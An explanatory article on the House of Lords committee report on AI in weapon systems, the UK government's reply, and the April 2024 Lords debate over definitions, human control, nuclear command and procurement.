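# The House of Lords debate on Lord Lisvane's AI weapons report, and how the report was received

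## The report and the government's written reply

A select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published the report *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* on 1 December 2023. The report deals mainly with autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The committee wanted ministers to define these weapons, keep people in control of them, press for international rules and tell Parliament much more. It did not ask the government to give the weapons up. The government replied in writing in February 2024, and the Lords debated the report and the reply on 19 April.

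Lord Lisvane, formerly Robert Rogers, chaired the committee. He was Clerk of the House of Commons (its most senior official) from 2011 to 2014, and had earlier been clerk to the Commons Defence Committee. He sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, a member of no party group.

### Origin and evidence

The Lords usually appoints a few special inquiry committees each year, each with about ten months to study a single subject. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed AI in weapons for 2023. The House of Lords Liaison Committee, in *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), chose it from 20 proposals, along with primary health care, schooling for 11- to 16-year-olds and horticulture. The Liaison Committee suggested that the inquiry examine the possible benefits and risks of AI in weapons, and whether the Ministry of Defence's strategy, its ethical policy and existing law were adequate.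 According to UNA-UK, a United Nations association that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, no committee in either House had focused on military AI before.

The House appointed the 13-member committee on 31 January 2023. The committee issued a public call for evidence on 6 March, according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*. It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against these weapons and gave evidence to the inquiry. Lisvane wrote in a PoliticsHome article, *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, that the evidence came from AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, industry, and people retired from the forces and the civil service. The computer scientist Stuart Russell appeared in June,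 on the same afternoon as a UN disarmament official. In September the committee questioned the people whose policy it was examining, including James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, and Paul Lincoln, the Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary, as the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland.

### Autonomous weapons, the law of war and human control

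With most weapons a person picks the target, as when a gunner sees a tank and fires at it. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told the committee that an autonomous weapon relies on sensors to determine exactly where and when to apply force. The commander chooses the area and activates the weapon. Its target then depends on what the sensors detect and how the software classifies it.

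UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a plain-language summary of the report, describes degrees of autonomy using a five-step scale that the committee borrowed from the Ministry of Defence. At the lowest step, a person operates everything. At the second, the system assists the operator. At the third, it carries out pre-set tasks that the operator starts. At the fourth, it performs an action the operator chooses, under supervision and in specified conditions. At the highest, it makes its own decisions within goals that people have set.

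International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check that a new weapon is lawful, which is known as a weapons review. When the committee sat, no treaty dealt specifically with AWS. States had been discussing them since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They had adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

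Under international humanitarian law, someone must be answerable for an attack. Much of the argument is therefore about "meaningful human control", which means enough human judgement over a weapon's use for a person to be answerable for what it does. Lisvane wrote in his PoliticsHome article that if a person is in control, a court can identify the decision-maker and hold them to account. But he added that a weapon with a human in the loop is no longer fully automatic, which some states may not like.

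The committee thought the amount of human control needed depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well the operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the weapon is used. The Ministry of Defence prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning human control whose kind and timing vary with the system and its setting. For example, the ministry said a fast air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

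### What the committee asked for

The ministry had promised in 2022 to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI. The committee found that this aspiration "has not lived up to reality". UK Parliament's press notice for the report, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, sets out four priorities for closing the gap.

The committee recommended that the government lead internationally on the regulation of AWS. It called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" and for a prohibition on systems that cannot comply with IHL. The instrument could be a binding treaty or possibly a non-binding statement of how existing law applies. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of nuclear attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and transmit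 the orders. It accepted that AI could make those systems more effective, but worried that AI would also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, that an enemy might hack a tool or corrupt its training data, and that officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

Lord Lisvane's committee recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS). A Lords committee on AI had asked in 2018 for a British definition in line with those of other countries, and the government had declined, though it later adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated". Lisvane's committee also drafted the wording, which appears in the UK government's written reply, *The Government Response to the Report* (2024). "Fully" autonomous weapon systems are those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and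 do so "without further intervention by an operator". "Partially" autonomous systems have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", for which the committee's examples are "identification, classification, interception and engagement". The definitions are deliberately loose. They mention no specific technology, so that new kinds of software would not make them outdated, and "partially" covers a great many weapons.

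The committee said people should stay in control of a weapon at every stage from design to deployment, and above all when it selects and attacks targets. Its reasons were moral agency and legal compliance. It wanted operators to have enough technical knowledge to override the machine, and it called on the ministry to write standards for testing AWS. The ministry should also show Parliament that its weapons reviews can deal with systems that keep learning after deployment, and say how much a system would have to change to trigger a new review.

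The report's final priority was procurement. Witnesses had described the ministry's buying as bureaucratic and lacking accountability, and the ministry itself as weak in software and data. The committee proposed that an independent committee of experienced executives overhaul the purchase of defence AI, and that outsiders regularly audit systems in service. It also complained that the ministry was offering AI specialists about half of what commercial firms paid. It accepted that fixing these problems might require revolutionary change, and warned that time was short.

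The committee demanded democratic consent throughout the report. It wanted more parliamentary time and information on military AI, including annual figures on defence AI spending, and warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability. Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* reported that the committee was "disappointed" that the ministry was not trying to find out what the public thought of AWS. The committee also wanted more openness from the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, the outside experts and officials who have advised the ministry since 2021. It asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes to be published, along with a yearly transparency report, and for the panel's remit to be widened to cover AWS and the practice of ethics in war.

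### What the government accepted

UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024) gives the official date of the reply as 21 February 2024, nearly three weeks after the two-month deadline. The government's web page gives 19 February, and Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* wrongly gives late March. The government answered all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations and ended by saying that "proceed with caution" mirrored the ministry's existing approach. Drone Wars UK took this as a sign that nothing would change.

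The committee and the government held similar positions on human control. The government committed to meaningful human control throughout the life of AI-enabled military systems and "entirely" agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility for using a weapon to a machine. It described layers of control, with testing and training before a weapon is used, targeting procedures and limits on the system during use, and reports and investigations afterwards. It did not set a minimum level of human involvement. The committee had conceded that a minimum would be hard to set but still wanted the ministry to work on one.

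The government also agreed that operators need proper training, though it said they need not know everything a software engineer knows. It was exploring whether to make "AI-enabled military operator" a distinct trade, possibly with licences and periodic recertification. It promised to keep ownership of defence data explicit in supplier contracts, pursue data-sharing with allies, and appoint someone to lead on AI talent and skills. It also said it would shortly publish "Dependable AI in Defence", a policy document for all the armed forces that would turn its ethical principles into working instructions.

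The government's most concrete promise concerned the ethics panel. It accepted that it had "more to do" and said it would shortly publish the panel's terms of reference, its membership and the minutes of its six meetings so far. On the yearly transparency report, it agreed only to examine "options". It did not widen the panel's remit because, it said, the existing terms already covered AWS and the practical application of ethics in conflict. The ministry's own second permanent secretary chaired the panel, and the government was still considering whether independent experts could look at sensitive cases.

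### Agreement without a plan

Elsewhere, the government called parliamentary accountability "of paramount importance" but offered no debating time and no new procedure for scrutiny. The ministry said it would share "suitable information" about secret programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", which it did not specify. It cited the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry as proof of good faith. That is fair up to a point, but the inquiry had closed in November 2023 and the government proposed nothing to replace it.

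The government objected to the request for spending figures on practical grounds. It argued that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that pricing it separately would be like pricing the AI in a smartphone. The ministry was looking for "medium-term solutions". The government also said that defence does not commonly consult or poll the general public, and it listed the ethics panel, public events, academic contacts and other people's research as ways of hearing different views.

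The government acknowledged that buying AI required significant change and said it would examine options for outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". It promised to review its testing policies and update them as necessary, but did not say what standards for data quality or for the interaction of operator and machine would contain. It agreed that weapons reviews would have to adapt to systems that learn, and that a material change to a weapon would require another review, but it did not set the thresholds the committee had asked for. The government admitted that it might not be able to match private employers' pay. It offered flexibility over allowances and cited the appeal of the work.

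### What the government refused

The government's plainest refusal was to define autonomous weapon systems (AWS). It did not intend to adopt "an official or operative definition of AWS at this time", and gave its reasons in paragraphs 8 to 11 of the reply. It said existing law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee. It also said others in the international debate would treat any official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning certain systems, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It objected that the committee's wording covered what a system could do, so a ban based on it might catch weapons whose controls prevented any autonomous behaviour in practice. Finally, it argued that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back responsible states while carrying on regardless. The main dispute in the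 April debate was whether a definition would have these effects.

In paragraphs 27 and 28, the government neither explicitly rejected nor accepted the call for swift agreement on an international instrument. It said that IHL already provides an effective framework for regulating new weapons, whatever technology they use. It named the Group of Governmental Experts as the right place for further talks. Britain had co-sponsored draft articles there in March 2023 on weapons that by their nature cannot comply with IHL, and in May it had joined 51 other states in a statement on the human role. More recently, it had supported a new mandate for the group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025, though "without prejudging its nature". The government was therefore willing to discuss the contents of an instrument but had not agreed that there should be one.

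The government answered the nuclear recommendation in a single paragraph, number 43, without accepting it. The committee had asked for a prohibition on AI anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications. The government instead repeated its public commitment to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This narrower pledge would allow AI to sift early-warning data, assess the threat and carry messages, provided that political leaders kept control of the weapons. Several of the dangers the committee had described, such as corrupted data or a correlation mistaken for a fact, arise before a leader makes any decision. The government said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment, but gave no reason for not seeking the ban.

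## Lord Lisvane's speech and the peers who wanted more from the government

The Lords debated the report on a take-note motion, which lets peers discuss a document without binding the government. According to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, Lord Lisvane opened the debate at 1.17 pm on Friday 19 April and the House rose at 3 pm. Seven of the sixteen peers who spoke were members of the committee, and another, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, had left it because of her work on the Labour front bench.

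### Two cheers for the government

Lisvane spoke for about 12 minutes. He said autonomous weapons were one of the most controversial uses of AI, so any such capability needed democratic endorsement. He then discussed each of the committee's four priorities in turn.

Lisvane began with international leadership. States had been debating autonomous weapons for years, and the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 had left defence out. He said that an effective international instrument "must be a high priority", without choosing between a binding treaty and a non-binding text. He said the international effort should include a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. He accepted that AI could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect these systems against cyberattack. But he feared that it would also spur arms races and make states more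 likely to escalate to nuclear use in a crisis.

His second priority was an operational definition, which he thought would help Britain make policy and give it more influence abroad. The third was human control, for the moral and legal reasons the report had given. The last was procurement, and he said "so be it" if fixing it took revolutionary change.

Lisvane welcomed six points in the government's reply, on human control, the licensing of operators, ethical principles, the ethics panel, data ownership and careers in defence AI. Apart from the commitment to human control, most were promises to explore, review or improve something.

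Lisvane said "Two cheers so far", then turned to five ways the government had fallen short. It would not define autonomous weapons, and he asked whether the minister had an update on "a trip down the Damascus road". It would not commit to an international instrument, though it claimed to want safe AI around the world. It had accepted the principle of parliamentary accountability but seemingly made "no effort to show how" it would work. Lisvane wanted Parliament to have information early enough to anticipate problems. The ministry could hardly object on grounds of secrecy, since the committee had noted that there were already "established ways" of handling sensitive material, a passage Computer Weekly quoted.

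The fourth shortfall Lisvane described was that the government accepted human control in nuclear command, control and communications but would not commit to removing AI entirely. This was a generous reading of the government's reply, which had promised only human political control of the weapons themselves. The committee's own position was not entirely clear either. Lisvane had told Army Technology in December that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might inform political and military decisions at a time of tension, and that the committee's concern was the risk of escalation if people left the decisions to AI. He did not say in the debate where intelligence gathering ends and nuclear command begins, a boundary that a complete ban would need to define.

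Finally, on procurement, the government had not said how it would create technical standards for AI weapons. Overall, Lisvane called its reply "of constructive intent" and hoped that this did not sound too grudging.

### Whether a definition could last

The ministry had told the committee that too narrow a definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. "I am not convinced", Lisvane said. He believed a "future-proofed" definition was possible, but he did not explain how to write one.

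In a UK Parliament transcript, one witness to the committee agreed with the government that a definition tied to particular technology would quickly become redundant. To avoid this, the witness proposed defining an autonomous weapon as "a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". Like the committee's own wording, this describes what the weapon does without specifying how.

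A functional definition lasts because it is broad, but its breadth also causes problems. The witness acknowledged that the wording covered air-defence systems on warships, active protection systems on tanks and even mines, as a very rudimentary case. A government that adopted it would have to admit that it already owned some of these weapons, and would then need further rules to separate the acceptable ones from the rest. Lisvane therefore had a good answer to the worry about obsolescence, but he had less to say about ministers' greater concern that other states would treat a British definition as the first step towards a ban.

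Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary who sat on the committee, spent his whole speech on the definition of autonomous weapons. He asked how Britain could help to regulate them "if we cannot find even provisional words with which to define" them. He compared the task to making a suit for a man "whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy" and whose existence is only a rumour. A provisional definition, he said, could change with the technology, and it would show what the government currently thought and let experts and dissenters test it. The government did use NATO's definition of "autonomous", but Browne thought this only a small step forward because it left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined.

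Browne also cited two of the committee's witnesses. Stuart Russell had said that the lack of specificity was creating damaging ambiguity in co-operation between governments. Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo had warned that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without ever describing them as such. Ministers feared that lawless states would exploit a definition, but Taddeo thought that the absence of one already suited them. Neither Browne nor the minister supported these predictions about how states bargain with an example from the talks. A British definition also would not oblige any other state to describe its weapons honestly. Browne's argument was stronger on domestic grounds, because Parliament cannot test a policy without knowing which weapons it covers.

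The government regularly stated that Britain neither had fully autonomous weapons nor intended to develop them. Lord Clement-Jones, who had proposed the inquiry, said that the lack of a definition allowed it to say this.

### A treaty by 2026, or a law at home

Clement-Jones went further than Lisvane on international law. He pointed to the growing use of drones, some of them potentially autonomous, in Libya, Syria and Ukraine. He quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had called weapons with the power to decide who lives or dies "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". Clement-Jones welcomed Britain's support for the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, but Britain had not endorsed any limits on their use. In its 2022 policy, the government had acknowledged a line that machines should not cross in combat decisions, but had not said where it was.

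He finished with a list of questions for the minister:

- Would the government respond positively to the call by Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross for states to negotiate a legally binding instrument by 2026?
- How would it take part in the conference on autonomous weapons that Austria was about to host in Vienna?
- What did it think AI targeting systems meant for international humanitarian law?
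- How would new international law threaten British defence interests?
- What was stopping it from adopting a definition?
- What was it doing to ensure meaningful human involvement throughout a system's life?
- Would it keep working towards a common understanding of these weapons, and of the limits on them, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons?

The question about defence interests was the most awkward for the government, whose reply had claimed that a treaty would threaten those interests but had not explained in any detail how. The first question was the most ambitious, because Clement-Jones was pressing for a treaty by a set date, while Lisvane would have accepted a non-binding text.

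States missed the date when the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that this was because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status unsettled. Ziegler (2026) described the result as minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so British support for a treaty in 2024 could not by itself have produced one there.

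Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, wanted legislation. He had worked on the 2018 Lords report on AI, which warned, as Airforce Technology reported, that without an agreed definition Britain could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". Holmes said that making a strategy without a definition was like nailing jelly to a wall, except that the jelly was gelignite, and he asked the minister to reopen the question of a definition.

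Holmes wanted public engagement on autonomous weapons, and on AI generally, like that of the inquiry into human fertilisation that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. He said that conceiving a child in a laboratory had once seemed terrifying but that people now regard it as an ordinary and welcome part of life, and he credited Warnock's public engagement for the change. The comparison supports the committee's complaint that the ministry was not finding out what the public thought. It works less well as a model for regulation, because a national law that can govern every fertility clinic in the country cannot govern a foreign army's weapons. Fear of those weapons was the government's main reason for avoiding limits on its own.

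### Moral responsibility and the reports from Gaza

Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a Conservative member of the committee, worried that machines' calculations leave out humanity, empathy and kindness, and that faster analysis might lead to escalation by leaving no time to consider the consequences. She cited the Post Office scandal, in which British sub-postmasters went to prison on the evidence of faulty accounting software, as a reason to distrust systems that outsiders cannot inspect. She also doubted that testing could establish a system's reliability before it was deployed. She hoped that future AI summits would discuss weapons.

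The Bishop of Newcastle, one of the Church of England bishops who sit in the Lords, began with the just war tradition, which requires force to be proportionate and to discriminate between combatants and others. The Bishop feared that armies would shift the moral burden of killing on to "a system that has no moral capacity and too much opacity". To prevent this, the Bishop proposed naming the values of military culture and building them into weapons from the start of development. The Bishop accepted that well-designed weapons might reduce or eliminate collateral damage, and did not call for abolishing them, noting that the committee's title included the word "proceed".

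Both speakers had Gaza in mind. Hodgson referred to Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly gave officers 20 seconds to consider each target. The Bishop mentioned a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets, and quoted an intelligence officer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Clement-Jones cited Lavender as a reason for urgency, and Lisvane called the reports from Gaza "clear evidence" that an international instrument could not wait.

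The figures came from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published only 16 days earlier, which drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. The army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Hodgson's wording made the 20 seconds sound like a general rule, but the figure came from one officer, who described spending about that long on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

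Israel disputed much of this. CNN's John reported in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) did not deny that the tool existed. The IDF called it "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Human Rights Watch (2024) later found evidence against the denial. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Its developers begin with people the military already suspects. An algorithm looks for features those people share, which might include their contacts, their chat groups or frequent changes of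 phone, and scores the rest of the population by how closely they resemble the suspects. Officers set the score above which a person can become a target. The weakness is that people in a war zone change phones and addresses for many innocent reasons. Under the laws of war, a person is presumed to be a civilian, and a high score in effect reverses that presumption.

No peer mentioned Habsora, or "the Gospel", a separate system that picks out buildings and other structures. The Conversation repeated a former intelligence officer's description of it as "a mass assassination factory". Israel has been more open about this side of its targeting. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israel itself said it used AI to find targets. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analyst for RUSI, a London defence think tank, doubted that Habsora was as sophisticated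 and autonomous as the press suggested. The analyst wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the Lavender reports had challenged many such assumptions, but that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

The peers were therefore right that serious reports existed, but the reports support Lisvane's argument for an instrument less well than he implied. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, concluded that neither Lavender nor Habsora is an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides whether to attack. A ban on weapons that attack without human intervention would not cover either system. Gaza is much better evidence for the committee's concern with human control. An officer who approves a machine's suggestion in 20 seconds has formally made the decision but exercised very little judgement. Ben Daniel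 (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, later argued that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, their signatures reveal "remarkably little" about who is being killed or why. The British government had promised meaningful human control without setting a minimum, and Lavender shows why a minimum might matter.

### Procurement, review and Labour's position

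Lord Mitchell, a Labour member of the committee, was the harshest critic of the government's reply. He called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", though he did not identify the errors. He had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date and complained that the government had "totally ignored" the request.

Mitchell made a good argument for the mechanism by pointing to two companies that the committee had barely mentioned or missed. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, appeared in only one footnote of the report, but less than five months after publication it was the third most valuable company on the American stock market. The committee had not come across Anduril, a Californian maker of AI-enabled attack drones, whose weapons Ukraine was now using.

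Mitchell also worried about procurement. The ministry had spent years buying hardware from firms such as BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, and he doubted that its officials had the temperament to deal with the "tech bros" of Silicon Valley. "We need translators", he said. The ministry could not easily hire them, because top AI programmers earned six- or seven-figure sums, so he suggested that private companies second staff to the public sector.

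Baroness Anderson spoke for the Labour opposition, which hoped to be in government soon, and she was more careful than Mitchell. She said she appreciated the government's concern about the legal pitfalls of a narrow definition, but the lack of an agreed one must make conversations with allies and industry harder, and defence was "rarely an ideal area for ambiguity". She asked whether the minister would consider "an agreed framework" if he found a definition unhelpful. She did not say what the framework would contain. It might have given allies a common vocabulary without the fixed legal boundary that ministers feared, but it could also have been too vague to answer Browne's complaint.

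Anderson, speaking from the front bench of Labour, the party most likely to take office, wanted British systems to operate within "currently agreed norms". She asked what new processes would keep people accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". On procurement, she promised that a Labour government would appoint a national armaments director. She did not support Clement-Jones's demand for new international law, and asked for neither a treaty nor a non-binding international instrument.

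Lisvane spoke last, at 2.59 pm. He said that 3 pm on a Friday was not an auspicious time for a long speech, and kept his short. He thanked Clement-Jones for the idea of the committee and the minister for "some positive announcements", and said that on other issues he and the minister would have to agree to disagree, "at least for the time being". He said the House would need to return to the subject before long, and peers then agreed the motion. Peers returned to the subject on 5 June 2026, in a debate on AI and society, when the Conservative peer Baroness Helic pressed ministers on what they were doing to build international controls on autonomous weapons, as the UK Defence Journal reported.

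## The minister's answer and the peers who wanted less caution

The Earl of Minto, a Conservative minister of state at the Ministry of Defence, answered for the government. Several peers had asked him for clearer limits on autonomous weapons, while five others had warned in different ways against restricting what Britain could do. Minto mostly sided with the five on the disputed points.

### "A gift to our adversaries"

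Minto began by saying that international humanitarian law (IHL) already governs autonomous weapons, so defining them would "not strengthen their lawful use". He was right about the law, because an attack on civilians is unlawful whatever the ministry calls the weapon. But the committee wanted a definition mainly so that ministers could make a clear policy and Parliament could test it, and Minto addressed neither purpose.

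He then argued that a definition could do harm, because states that flout the law could use it in negotiations "to constrain the capabilities and legitimate research of responsible nations". For the same reason, the government did not support swift agreement of an international instrument, which "would be a gift to our adversaries". This was blunter than the government's written reply, which had neither accepted nor rejected the committee's call.

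Minto did not explain how adversaries would use this gift. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so no hostile government could impose a treaty on Britain there. Writing for the campaign group Article 36 in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Elizabeth Minor pointed out that the UN General Assembly can act by majority, but a treaty made that way would still bind only the states that joined it. The harm would have to come through political pressure, with Britain accepting limits because its allies and public expected it to, and Russia ignoring them.

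The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher who had served 15 years in the Territorial Army, made this argument more clearly than the minister did. He said many countries pay lip service to IHL and use it "to try to shackle us, who tend to obey it". His example was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Britain has joined but other military powers, including one of its allies, have not. Yet he said he agreed with that ban "absolutely", because of the danger these weapons leave behind.

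Minto said the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, "not a definition or document". Trained and experienced people would plan and control every military activity that used AI. He said British forces would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". That inference is doubtful because, as the reports about Lavender suggested, a person can be involved and still have little control.

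Minor had asked the government to be more specific about whether it would accept a weapon that identified people as targets by their biometrics, whether the description of a target could change after activation without a person approving the change, and whether troops could use a weapon without knowing what else it might mistake for a target. Erroll asked a similar question in the debate, about how much harm to bystanders a drone's makers should allow if it is programmed to search for a particular person's face. Minto's principle does not settle any of these cases.

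He repeated the written reply's pledge on nuclear weapons. He also said that Britain and its allies would develop norms for responsible military AI, and identify and attribute dangerous uses of it.

Minto did give some figures. The ministry had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. It had tripled its spending on AI research in three years, to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and had spent £115 million over the whole period. Since AI is a component of many other systems, he thought the ministry was probably spending about £400 million on it outside raw research. The committee had wanted an official annual figure rather than a rough estimate, but this gave Parliament something to compare with later years.

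### The case for fewer restraints

Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative former defence minister who sat on the committee, gave the example of Phalanx, a gun that defends Royal Navy ships at close range. The crew can operate it manually or let it identify and fire on incoming targets by itself. Hamilton said he would be surprised if the navy were not using it automatically in the Red Sea, where Houthi missiles were a constant threat. He argued that Phalanx saves sailors' lives, so people should be careful about wanting to stop "all lethal robots".

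The committee had proposed to ban only autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL, whereas Phalanx is a good argument against banning all of them. According to Hamilton, even the campaign Stop Killer Robots had told the committee that its objections did not apply to Phalanx. The gun was more awkward for the minister, because little more than an hour after Hamilton described it, Minto told the House that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapons systems. He may have meant the term more narrowly, but without a definition the House could not know what he meant.

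Hamilton also admitted that he supported the committee's position on international law less than he perhaps should, "having signed up to the committee report". He was certain that "nothing whatever is going to happen", because states did not agree on tightening the law. States failed to open treaty negotiations in Geneva in November 2026, so his prediction has held so far.

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former chief of the defence staff and another member of the committee, complained that some witnesses were "technical doom-mongers" and that others made an ethical puzzle out of the practical problem of managing a battlefield. He thought civilised armed forces already regulated lethal force remarkably well, and that people would nearly always make the decision where law or ethics was at stake. He said Britain had so much to gain from AI that it "would be mad not to proceed". He argued that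 British forces were short of money and so had to be clever and technically ambitious, and he asked Minto to promise that "undue caution" would not hold them back. Houghton declared that he advised three companies with an interest in defence AI, including Thales.

His argument relies heavily on the word "nearly". The committee was concerned about the exceptions, and about weapons that might make them more common. Houghton did, however, call the need to preserve human control perhaps the committee's most important finding.

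Earl Attlee, a Conservative, gave two examples that support opposite conclusions. In one, an officer controlling a drone has read intelligence that enemy units are losing cohesion. The drone finds an armoured battalion group with its vehicles parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, and the soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would realise that the unit had given up and must not be attacked, but a drone choosing its own targets might not.

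Attlee's other example was the war in Ukraine, where he expected both sides to jam the radio links to each other's drones. He said that if a country fighting for survival had drones that could find and attack targets without a link, it would have to let them do so to avoid losing the war or suffering heavy casualties.

Lord Clement-Jones said that Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself", but the examples are compatible. The battalion shows what an autonomous drone could get wrong, and the jamming shows why armies would use one anyway. Attlee also said that a country would have to use such drones "absent any relevant treaty". He expected a treaty to be hard to negotiate, but his wording implies that one might make a difference.

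Both of his worries have since become more pressing. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. This was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, said that if Britain needed a bigger navy, it would need AI to make the most of its ships and crews. The navy was already using or developing AI to hunt mines, recognise submarines by sound and decide which incoming threats to deal with first. He wanted Parliament to accept more risk in trials and to spare officials "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure" when they tried new ways of buying. He also doubted that the ministry should have to publish its annual spending on AI, since AI would soon be part of almost everything.

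Stevens mainly objected to the way people proposed to regulate. He argued that AI is a range of general-purpose technologies, so treating it as a separate class of weapon would be "a category mistake". He preferred the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that more than 50 countries had endorsed, though not Russia or China. The category-mistake argument counts strongly against a law on "AI weapons", but not against the committee's definition, which refers to what a weapon does and does not mention AI.

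Erroll also complained that Parliament is "no good at scrutinising at high speed". Lord Mitchell's example of Anduril, the arms company the committee had missed, suggests that Erroll was right. But slow scrutiny is also a reason for the permanent review Mitchell wanted. Erroll accepted the need for scrutiny and for human control at the end of the process. Houghton asked for "persistent and dynamic stewardship" of the subject.

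### The definition Britain had already co-sponsored

Attlee was "relaxed" about the government's refusal to define autonomous weapons, because a definition might leave out something nobody had foreseen. Lord Browne's proposal for a provisional definition deals with that risk. The government's own record is a harder problem for its case.

The Ministry of Defence used to have a definition of an autonomous system, and in a written answer of May 2018, *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), it told Parliament that it had no plans to change the definition. It had described fully autonomous weapons as machines able "to understand higher-level intent" and to decide what to do without depending on human oversight. Watts objected in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that this set a very high and possibly unattainable standard, and differed from the definitions that many other states used.

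In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark thought the ministry's definition covered only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI. He presumed the ministry had such weapons in mind when it said it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry later withdrew the doctrine containing the definition, but ministers kept giving the assurance.

In March 2023, Britain and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United States) submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the Geneva talks. Its definition of autonomous weapon systems has the same wording, from "once activated" to "by an operator", as the definition of "fully" autonomous weapons that the Lords committee proposed nine months later and the government refused to adopt.

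The committee could have made this point, because Minor had quoted the wording in April 2023 and called it a working definition "which the UK has endorsed". But the committee did not mention it in its formal conclusions on the definition, and referred only to the flexible definitions of "other states and organisations". In a separate recommendation, the committee asked how the government would implement the draft articles at home. The Ministry of Defence replied that it "entirely" agreed, in the same document in which it refused the definition. No peer raised the matter in the debate.

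The government can reply that a label in a negotiating paper is not national policy. The six states adopted the wording only for the purposes of their paper, "without prejudice" to other uses of the term, and stated that the articles created no new legal obligation. But the committee had asked only for an operational definition, and ministers could have attached the same reservation to it.

The ministry's other reason for refusing was its fear that the committee's definition would catch weapons for what they *could* do, whatever controls applied in practice. Phalanx, for example, might count as fully autonomous even with the gun under manual control, because it can still find and fire on targets by itself. That would matter if states banned everything the definition covered. The draft articles, which Britain had already helped to write, avoid this problem by defining autonomous weapons broadly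 and prohibiting only those designed to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. The articles permit other autonomous weapons, subject to testing, legal review and precautions such as limits on their targets, area and time of operation.

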